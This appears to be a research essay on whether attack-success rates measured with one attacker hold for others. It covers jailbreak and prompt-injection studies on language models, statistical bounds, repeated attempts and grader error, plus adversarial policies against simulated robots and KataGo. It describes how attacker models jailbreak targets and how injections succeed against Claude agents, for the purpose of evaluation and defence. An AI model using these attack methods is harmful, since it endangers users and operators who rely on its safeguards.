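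Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle of the top can be very wide. In Go, each player could begin by placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. Both players would then look up the winner for that pair of numbers in a table and play to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle. The order of 180 stones can encode about 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. People are unlikely to play like this. The paper places these strategies in the middle because they are designed neither to win nor to lose.

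The evidence that the ends are narrow is experimental. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players, mostly search programs that looked ahead by different amounts, and sorted them into layers. The top layer contains the players in the sample's Nash equilibrium, a mixture of players that no player in the sample can beat on average. The researchers removed those players and repeated the process on the rest to get each following layer. A large layer has no single best member, so its size measures the amount of cycling. In games such as Connect Four and a small version of Go, the layers were largest at middling skill and shrank towards both ends.

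Later studies found the same shape in human games of chess (*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, 2021) and in Chinese chess (*JiangJun*, 2023). But in Blotto, where players secretly divide an army among several battlefields, the layers kept growing with skill. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) also questions some of the original examples. In three of them, including a set of programs trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, the number of non-transitive relations was strongly correlated with strength, unlike in the board game Hex.

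If the spinning-top picture is right, an evaluator can trust rankings more when both players are close to perfect play. A trained attacker may be far below that level. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can find very weak strategies that still beat the chosen opponents. One example is the Go attacker that beats the champion program KataGo but loses to amateurs. The argument also concerns games in which both sides have the same options, whereas an email assistant and its attacker have different jobs, so rankings may behave differently for language models.

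### How well general skill predicts attack success

Much of the direct evidence from language models supports the inference. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They retrained the attacking models not to refuse, then had them use four published jailbreaking methods on 50 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and each pair's score came from its most successful method. The researchers measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

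An attacker's average success across targets rose almost in a straight line with its test score, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a curve. If *a* and *t* are the test scores of attacker and target, written as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)),

and the predicted success rate *s* satisfies

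logit(*s*) = *k*δ + *b*.

Panfilov and colleagues fitted *k* and *b* separately for each target, and the median curve has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. On the median curve, an attacker that scores 62 percent on the test, about the level of the strongest one in the study, would succeed on 68 percent of requests against a target that scores 40 percent, 31 percent against one that also scores 62 percent, and 7 percent against one that scores 82 percent. A curve fitted to one family of models, Qwen2.5, also closely matched the results for commercial reasoning models that they had left out of the fit.

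Newer results show the same pattern. Kurakin and colleagues used four Gemini models as attackers against seven targets, with 150 queries per scenario. The most capable attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, had the highest success rate against every target. It succeeded in 77 percent of scenarios on average, compared with 58 to 61 percent for the others. The ranking of the other three varied slightly by target, but the differences were small enough to be chance. An evaluator who had tested with Argon would have been right to expect less from the other three, but one who had tested only with those three could have badly underestimated Argon. When Argon was the target, all three scored zero, while Argon succeeded against a copy of itself in 13 percent of scenarios, and in 34 percent with the full budget of 320 queries.

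Four early Llama models are clear exceptions to Panfilov and colleagues' curve. They resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted, which the researchers tentatively attribute to unusually heavy safety training. The researchers also acknowledge that the curve may not apply to a weak model trained specifically to attack, because its test score would be a poor measure of its new skill, though they add that existing attackers of this kind often do poorly against newer targets. Even among attackers without this training, success correlated more closely with scores on the social-science parts of the test than on the science and mathematics parts, so two models with the same total score may differ in the skills that matter for persuasion.

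The trend also can't put a limit on any individual attacker's success, for a statistical reason. For each target, the fitted curve only rises with the attacker's score, so it can't represent a reversal like the one between attackers A and B, which would show up as scatter around the curve. Suppose the trend predicts 30 percent success for the evaluator's attacker and 20 percent for each of twenty weaker ones, and actual results vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the evaluator's attacker gets exactly 30 percent, each weaker attacker has about a one-in-four chance of beating it. If their results are independent and normally distributed, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. The trend is real in this example, but it describes the typical weaker attacker, and a safety claim about weaker opponents depends on the most successful of them.

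Some real attackers are much stronger or weaker than their size suggests. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models try to talk nine targets into answering 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 obtained the most harmful grade of answer on 90 percent of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71 percent, and Qwen3 235B on 13 percent. Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters, but it often told the target which tactics it was about to use, or forgot its role and started trying to prevent the jailbreak. An evaluator who had relied on Qwen3 as the strong attacker would have badly underestimated Grok 3 Mini. The order of the top two depends on the measure, since Grok 3 Mini had the higher average harm score over the whole conversation. It kept asking for more detail, while DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped once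 it had a harmful answer.

A list of known strategies can also make a weak attacker more successful. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself without such a list, it succeeded in 9 percent of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios. With a list that the researchers had prepared by attacking an older model, it succeeded in 27 percent. The same list barely helped Gemini 4 Argon, which went from 65 to 66 percent. Flash remained well behind Argon, but it improved without any change to the model, so an evaluator who ranks opponents by general skill also has to consider which strategies they might have read.

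### The price of preparing for the worst

Developers sometimes try to protect a system from strong attackers by training it against the worst attack they can find. Liu and colleagues argue that this can make the system too cautious, so that it performs worse when attacks are weak or absent. In their tests on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, two controllers trained for robustness, WocaR and PA-ATLA, show this trade-off. Under the PA-AD attack, WocaR earned an average reward of 4,269 and PA-ATLA earned 3,840. Without an attack, WocaR earned 6,032 and PA-ATLA earned 6,289. On these averages, WocaR is the better choice only if PA-AD attacks occur in more than about 37 percent of runs. However, the difference without an attack is smaller than the variation between PA-ATLA's runs, and the trade-off does not appear on the four-legged Ant robot, where WocaR has the higher average both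 with and without the attack.

The loss of performance may also be avoidable. Liu and colleagues' system keeps several policies and shifts towards whichever earns the most reward against the current attacker. On the simulated walking robot Walker2d, it earned 6,319 without an attack and 5,803 under PA-AD, while the best results among the three other controllers were 4,178 and 2,722. However, it can need up to 800 runs to find the right policy. Failures during those runs do no harm in a simulation, but an email assistant could forward someone's tax documents before it adapts, and it couldn't get them back.

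## When does a failure rate measured with one attacker hold for another?

Two attackers can get different failure rates from the same email assistant because they send it different mixes of messages. Suppose the assistant always ignores instructions in fake invoices but obeys those in 40 percent of fake calendar invitations. An evaluator's attacker that sends 95 percent invoices and 5 percent invitations succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts. A fraudster whose messages are no better written, but who sends 70 percent invoices and 30 percent invitations, succeeds in 12 percent.

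To generalise this, treat each attacker as a probability distribution over the inputs that the system meets. Write *P*(*x*) for the probability that the evaluator's attacker produces input *x*, *Q*(*x*) for the probability that another attacker does, and *f*(*x*) for the chance that the system fails on *x*. If an attack takes several messages, *x* stands for the whole exchange. The two failure rates are

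*F*(*P*) = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*) and *F*(*Q*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

where the sums run over all possible inputs. The evaluator has measured *F*(*P*) and wants to know about *F*(*Q*).

### How far apart the two rates can be

Subtracting one rate from the other gives

*F*(*Q*) − *F*(*P*) = Σ [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)] *f*(*x*).

Since *f*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, the difference is largest if the system fails on every input that the new attacker produces more often, and on no others. It then equals the sum of those increases in probability, which is the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*. The same argument works with the attackers swapped, so

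|*F*(*Q*) − *F*(*P*)| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

The fraudster sends invitations 25 percentage points more often than the evaluator's attacker, so the distance between their mixtures of messages is 25 points. An evaluator who knew only the two mixtures and the 2 percent rate could conclude that the fraudster succeeds at most 27 percent of the time.

Another limit comes from ratios. Suppose the new attacker produces no input more than *M* times as often as the old one, so that *Q*(*x*) ≤ *M* · *P*(*x*) for every *x*. Then

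*F*(*Q*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) *f*(*x*) ≤ *M* · Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = *M* · *F*(*P*).

The fraudster sends invitations six times as often and invoices less often, so *M* is 6 and the limit is 12 percent, which is the rate the fraudster achieves. Ratios are especially useful when failures are rare. If the measured rate were one in a million, the limit from the ratio would be six in a million, while the limit from the total variation distance would still be 25 percent.

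Both calculations assume that the two attackers draw their invitations from the same pool. Two language models will almost never write exactly the same email, so the total variation distance between them is close to 1, which puts no useful limit on the second attacker's failure rate, and *M* can be enormous. Sorting the emails into types gives smaller numbers, but the limits then hold only if the assistant is equally likely to fail on both attackers' emails of each type. An evaluator can compute the probability that its own attacking model would write a particular email, but not the probability that a real attacker would, so *M* usually has to be assumed for real attackers.

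The same ratio appears in importance sampling, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to a model's responses to one fixed query. It samples from a version of the model altered to produce harmful responses more often, then weights each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. This can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5 percent chance of including any harmful response. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the method can fail when the altered model gives too little probability to some of the original model's failures. Their weights become extremely large, which can make the estimate unreliable. An evaluator whose attacker rarely sends calendar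 invitations has a similar problem, but can't compute the weights.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the evaluator's attacker fails in all 300 independent trials. If its true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that this attacker's success rate is below about 1 percent. For an attacker that fails in all *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is about 3/*n*.

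For another attacker, the limit is *M* times higher. The table shows the new attacker's limit after 300 clean trials and how many clean trials the evaluator would need to lower it to 1 percent.

| Most that any input's frequency can rise (*M*) | Limit after 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same attacker) | 1% | 300 |
| 5 | 5% | 1,500 |
| 50 | 50% | 15,000 |
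| No maximum (inputs the old attacker never produces) | None | No number is enough |

The last row applies if the evaluator's attacker never sends calendar invitations. The 300 trials then contain no information about invitations, and a fraudster who sends only invitations could succeed every time. If 10 percent of the fraudster's messages are invitations, and none of the others is more than five times as frequent as in the test, the limit is 15 percent. The invitations contribute 10 percent, since all of them might work, and the other messages contribute 5 percent.

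Changing where an attack arrives can have a similar effect. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. If the attempts were independent, the success rate there would be below about 1.5 percent. But when the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

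NIST, the US standards agency, reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier prompt injections much better than its predecessor. When the agency's AI centre tested the upgraded model with attacks developed specifically for it, the attacks succeeded far more often. The low failure rate measured with the earlier attacks was accurate for those attacks, but it did not hold for attackers who had studied the new model.

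### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1 percent and *k* = 100, this is 63 percent. So a system that passed the 300-trial test could still be more likely than not to fail at least once if the same attacker made a hundred attempts.

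Attempts are often correlated, however, because some targets are easier than others. Suppose the attack always works on one inbox in a hundred and never works on the rest. The average success rate is again 1 percent, but after a hundred attempts on each inbox, the attacker has still broken into only one in a hundred. If the attacker keeps the same method and the chance of success varies between inboxes, applying the formula to the average rate overstates how many inboxes will fail.

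The Claude Opus 4.6 results through the graphical interface show such a gap. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the success rate would have reached 98 percent by the twentieth try, but VentureBeat reports 78.6 percent by the 200th. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning, reports that repeating prompt injections in tests by the US AI Safety Institute raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had the same independent 57 percent chance, two attempts would have reached 82 percent.

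*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why averages like these grow more slowly. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But if many problems have a very small chance of success, they account for most of the failures that remain once the easier problems are solved. The average chance of failure across problems then follows a power law, which declines much more slowly.

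Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to predict the effect of more attempts. They make *n* attempts at each harmful request and fit a curve to how the chance of success varies between requests. They then predict the share of requests that will have succeeded at least once after *N* attempts, *S*(*N*), from

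1 − *S*(*N*) = [1 − *S*(*n*)] · (*n*/*N*)^α,

where α comes from the fitted curve. If 40 percent of requests have resisted 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20 percent should still resist after 1,000. In tests on 159 requests, with three attacks, two target models and two graders, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the independent-attempts formula to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12 points. One weakness of the simpler method is that it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as permanently safe.

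The ranking of attacks can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attacker that adds text to the end of a request did better on the first attempt than a crude attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization. By the fifteenth attempt the crude attack was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for the trained attacker. An evaluator who compared only first attempts would have chosen the attacker that is less dangerous when people can keep trying. Feng and colleagues also warn that their fitted values describe one set of requests and one combination of attacker, target and grader, so the values must be fitted again for a new attacker.

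Learning between attempts changes the calculation again. If *p*ⱼ is the chance that attempt *j* succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ).

An attacker whose success rate stays at 1 percent has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the rate instead rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, that chance is 99.8 percent, although the first few attempts would look almost identical in both cases. The operator can learn too. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that realistic tests of models behind an online service should limit the number of queries, because the operator may ban the user or fix the weakness.

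### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call that chance the query's elicitation probability, and forecast how high it will be for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

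Their method has three steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* to forecast the riskiest of *n* queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. It means that if the highest elicitation probability is written as a power of ten, the size of the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in a thousand is above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives a forecast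 of about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and doing so once more gives about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment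 that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

These results are about sending more queries from the same source. The forecast assumes that the later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues say they study attackers who do not adapt. If an attacker reads the model's refusals and rewrites its queries, the later queries come from a different distribution, and the fitted line may no longer hold.

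A forecast based on one attacker can be wrong for another even if neither adapts. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues asked whether someone with a fixed budget should have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a few queries or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku write many. In one example, Sonnet's riskiest query was more dangerous than Haiku's for the same number of queries, and the danger grew faster as the number of queries increased. A line fitted to Haiku's queries would therefore have underestimated the risk from Sonnet's.

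If an evaluator could justify a value of *M*, the forecast would still be usable. If queries above some level of risk appear on average once in *M* × *n* draws from the old attacker, they appear on average at most once in *n* draws from the new one. With *M* = 50, the evaluator would cover 10,000 queries from the new attacker by reading the line at 500,000. This doesn't work for kinds of query that the old attacker never writes, because no point on the line accounts for them.

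### Why published rates are hard to compare

Published success rates often differ in how many attempts each attacker had. Huang and colleagues reported 89 percent for an attack that varies the target's sampling settings and 31 percent for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first attack had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while GCG had one. They also sent unaltered requests to one of the Llama 2 models 50 times each, with settings that made its answers more random, and got at least one success on 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88 percent on the same model in an earlier evaluation, though with a different grader. Much of a sophisticated attack's measured success may therefore come from repeated attempts.

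Choices about what to count can change the failure rate even when the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues point out that a tester who tries one jailbreak that works and then stops will report a 100 percent failure rate, while a tester who also tries 99 that fail will report 1 percent. Evaluators also treat some requests as harmful that aren't. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one collection included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and complying with it would not reasonably violate the provider's policy.

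Small technical choices also change the measured failure rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against a Llama 3.1 model with several reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as conversation formatting and the model's numerical precision. GCG's success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent, but fell to 47 percent when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede the user's request.

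The grader, usually another language model, adds its own errors. If a share α of responses is truly harmful, the grader will on average report

(true positive rate) · α + (false positive rate) · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time. A grader labels about 80 percent of each system's responses correctly, but its labels give failure rates of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other because it makes different kinds of errors on them. In an analysis of more than five million responses, Beyer and colleagues found that two common graders gave success rates that differed by up to 25 percent for specific attacks.

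*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated graders with human judgement. Of 6,642 responses that one grader had marked as harmful, people considered only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other graders did only slightly better than chance. This test is harder than ordinary grading because it leaves out the obvious refusals that the first grader had already recognised. But the grading errors were large enough to change the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, the attack that repeatedly tries random changes had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards.

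Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging, because every attempt gives the grader another chance to be wrong. If a grader independently misflags each harmless response with a probability of 1 percent, a perfectly safe system will appear to fail in 63 percent of scenarios after 100 attempts. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking at least a small sample of responses, such as 100, for every new attack or defence. That would catch a badly miscalibrated grader, but it isn't enough for attacks with many attempts. A grader that makes no mistakes on 100 harmless responses could still have a false positive rate of 3 percent, which would make the same system appear to fail in 95 percent of scenarios after 100 attempts. For these attacks, Beyer and colleagues particularly recommend also screening the responses flagged as successful attacks by hand.

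## What have trained attackers found and missed in games?

Games are good for testing both inferences because wins are easy to count and researchers can train several attackers in turn against the same frozen program. If a later attacker does much better than an earlier one, the earlier score was a poor estimate of the worst case, even if nobody knows what the worst case is. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2024.

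### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play, in which each player practises against earlier versions of its opponent. The robots had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3 percent as many, and received a reward only at the end of a game.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained by ordinary self-play won 47 percent of games, while one trained as an attacker won 86 percent. The attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games, so strange behaviour alone does not explain the attacker's success.

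To test whether seeing the attacker made the runner fall, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its opponent's real position with a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99 percent of its games against the attacker. It did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, losing 78 percent of those games. The attacker was therefore the more dangerous opponent only when the runner could see.

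Some trained attackers won less often than ordinary opponents. In a sumo match between humanoids, a player that falls over loses immediately, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary self-play opponents did, so an evaluator who took these scores as the worst case would have underestimated opponents that already existed. The attack worked even less well on four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what the victim observes. The humanoids observed 24 numbers describing the positions of the attacker's joints, while the four-legged robots observed only 15.

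Training the runner further against its attacker, in an attempt to fix its weakness, cut the attacker's win rate to about 10 percent. A runner retrained against only the attacker lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A runner retrained against both did better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57 percent of games, up from 48 percent before the retraining.

Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired runners, and these won at least as often as the original had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runners. The 10 percent figure therefore applied only to the old attacker. The repair does seem to have protected the runners from being confused at a distance, since the new attackers had to make contact.

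These robots played worse than people would, so it was possible that a much more capable system would have no such weaknesses.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning with a search that explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a version of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Without search, that version was comparable to a top-100 European player, and they estimate that with 4,096 visits per move it was much stronger than any human.

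The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play, it had gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this access.

The attacker trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

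When the attacker searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, much as Timbers and colleagues' attacker used its opponent's policy. In the simpler version, the attacker predicts the move that KataGo's network would suggest without search. In the more exact version, it also simulates KataGo's search, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. One attacker, using the same network in both versions, won 15 percent of games against KataGo with eight visits when it used the simpler version and 88 percent when it used the more exact one.

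The attacker started with random parameters, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum, as Timbers and colleagues did. The attacker first played an early checkpoint of KataGo and moved on to a later one once it was winning often enough. After the attacker reached the latest checkpoint, they gradually gave KataGo more search. The attacker could also learn something from games it lost, because KataGo's training method trains the network to predict things besides the result, such as who will own each point on the board.

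### Two weaknesses in the same program

The first attacker learned to make KataGo end the game too early. The attacker took one corner of the board and left stones scattered through the territory that KataGo appeared to control. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained on, it got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, so it lost. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

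A Go player might call this attack a trick with the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games, so an evaluator could say with 95 percent confidence that it would win less than about 0.3 percent of games against the patched program.

But repeating the training against the fixed program produced an attacker that won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo without search, and 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. This attacker exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent, and often its estimate shows that it is losing only one move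 before the capture.

More search helps KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games against it at 10 million visits. At that setting, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Finding the second weakness took about 2,223 GPU-days, over a hundred times as much compute as finding the first. The attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against KataGo when it used a lot of search. An evaluator with ten times the first attacker's compute could have run out during that period of little improvement and concluded that search made KataGo safe.

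The attacks' success also depended on the version of KataGo. An attacker that had learned to beat an early checkpoint did poorly against later ones, and the finished attacker did well against a middle checkpoint but not against the early one. An attacker that does well against the newest version may therefore do poorly against an older, generally weaker one.

### A bad Go player that beats KataGo

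Both attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they lose to human amateurs. An evaluator who expected better Go players to be more dangerous would have tested KataGo against the best program available. That was KataGo itself, and a program wins only half its games against an identical copy. The amateurs who beat the ring attacker are better at Go than it is, but they would have almost no chance against KataGo with normal play.

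Skill at Go may even hinder an attacker. In a later experiment, researchers started an attacker from KataGo's own parameters instead of random ones. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other attackers had clearly improved. It might have improved with more training. The ring attacker did best when it searched between 128 and 600 visits per move, and more search may have made it worse.

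People can use the ring attack without a computer. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

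The trained attacker was much less successful against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Its search still modeled every opponent as KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies. Judged on access alone, the human expert was the weaker attacker, since the expert could not query any program's network during a game. But the expert understood the idea of the attack and could adapt it to a new opponent. Anyone who relied on the 6.1 percent figure to judge Leela Zero's safety would have badly underestimated the danger from people.

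### Three attempts at a defence

Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has included positions from the ring attack in its training. At first only 0.08 percent of its practice games used these positions, but that was enough to defeat the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version playing with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of games against the same version playing with 4,096 visits.

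*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three more thorough defences would hold. The first was the same training on hand-picked positions, which by then had run for much longer. The second was to alternate between training attackers and training KataGo to beat them, for nine rounds. The third was to use a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans.

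New attackers beat all of the defended programs. The table shows the computing power used to train each attacker, as a share of that used to train its victim, and how often the attacker won at each number of visits per move the victim was given.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Share of victim's training compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring attacker | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million |
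| KataGo, May 2023, hand-picked positions | Ring attacker, retrained | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-picked positions | "Gift" attacker | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-picked positions | Ring attacker, retrained | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-picked positions | Ring attacker, retrained | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
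| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate attacker, "atari" | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate attacker, "stall" | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring attacker, retrained | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The shares include any training that an attacker inherited from an earlier one. The share for the transformer's attacker is so high because most of that attacker's training had gone into beating the original KataGo, while the transformer itself had trained for only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the attacker to the transformer took 409 GPU-days on top of the inherited training. Wang and colleagues had put the original attacker's share at 14 percent, but Tseng and colleagues revised the estimate. Each figure reflects the compute used for one successful attack, and a better training method might need less.

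In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo gives the attacker two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule.

KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attacker and the latest ring attacker to its training. The gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits then fell from 91 percent to no wins in 200 games, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then spent 293 GPU-days retraining an older ring attacker against the new version, and it won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits. It formed larger, more oblong rings, which a human player would find as easy to deal with as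 the earlier ones.

This last attacker also did well against the December 2023 version, which it had not trained on. At 65,536 visits it won 35 percent of games, while the attacker retrained specifically on that version, for 1,098 GPU-days from the same starting point, won 27 percent. Tseng and colleagues guess that the longer-trained attacker had happened to find a narrow form of the ring attack that was hard to improve. An evaluator comparing the two attackers by training time, or by how closely their training matched the target, would have picked the less dangerous one.

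### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The nine rounds are especially informative because each attacker trained against the current version of the defended program. An evaluator could discount the pass attacker's score of zero against the fixed KataGo because that attacker had no chance to adapt.

In each round, the researchers first trained KataGo, which played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. They then froze the improved KataGo and trained the attacker to beat it. Defence took 282 GPU-days for all nine rounds, compared with 5,114 for attack.

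KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each attacker when it had 256 visits. From the fifth round on, the attackers also made slower progress. When KataGo had 16 or more visits, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did particularly badly against the versions they had trained against. At that stage, it would have been reasonable to think that KataGo was running out of weaknesses.

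The ninth attacker trained for longer than most, and it won 59 percent of games against the final version at 4,096 visits. It also beat all the earlier versions at that setting, including the three that had looked robust, so those versions' own attackers had missed a weakness. This was at least partly because their training failed to find the ninth attacker's strategy, since all the attackers had the same network architecture and the earlier ones could have represented it.

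Tseng and colleagues think that the unsuccessful attackers got stuck in local minima, meaning that each settled on a strategy that small changes could not improve. They are less sure in the appendix, where they say that attacking the three versions may have required more training time. The sixth and eighth attackers also had only about 300 GPU-days each, compared with 1,005 for the ninth. Whichever explanation is right, the low scores badly underestimated what an opponent could do.

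The original KataGo, with no defence and no special training, beat the final version more often than even the ninth attacker did, winning 66 percent of games when both had 4,096 visits. The comparison with the attacker is not like-for-like, since the attacker used only 600 visits, but the result shows that the defence had made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. An ordinary opponent also did better than the trained attacker in the sumo matches.

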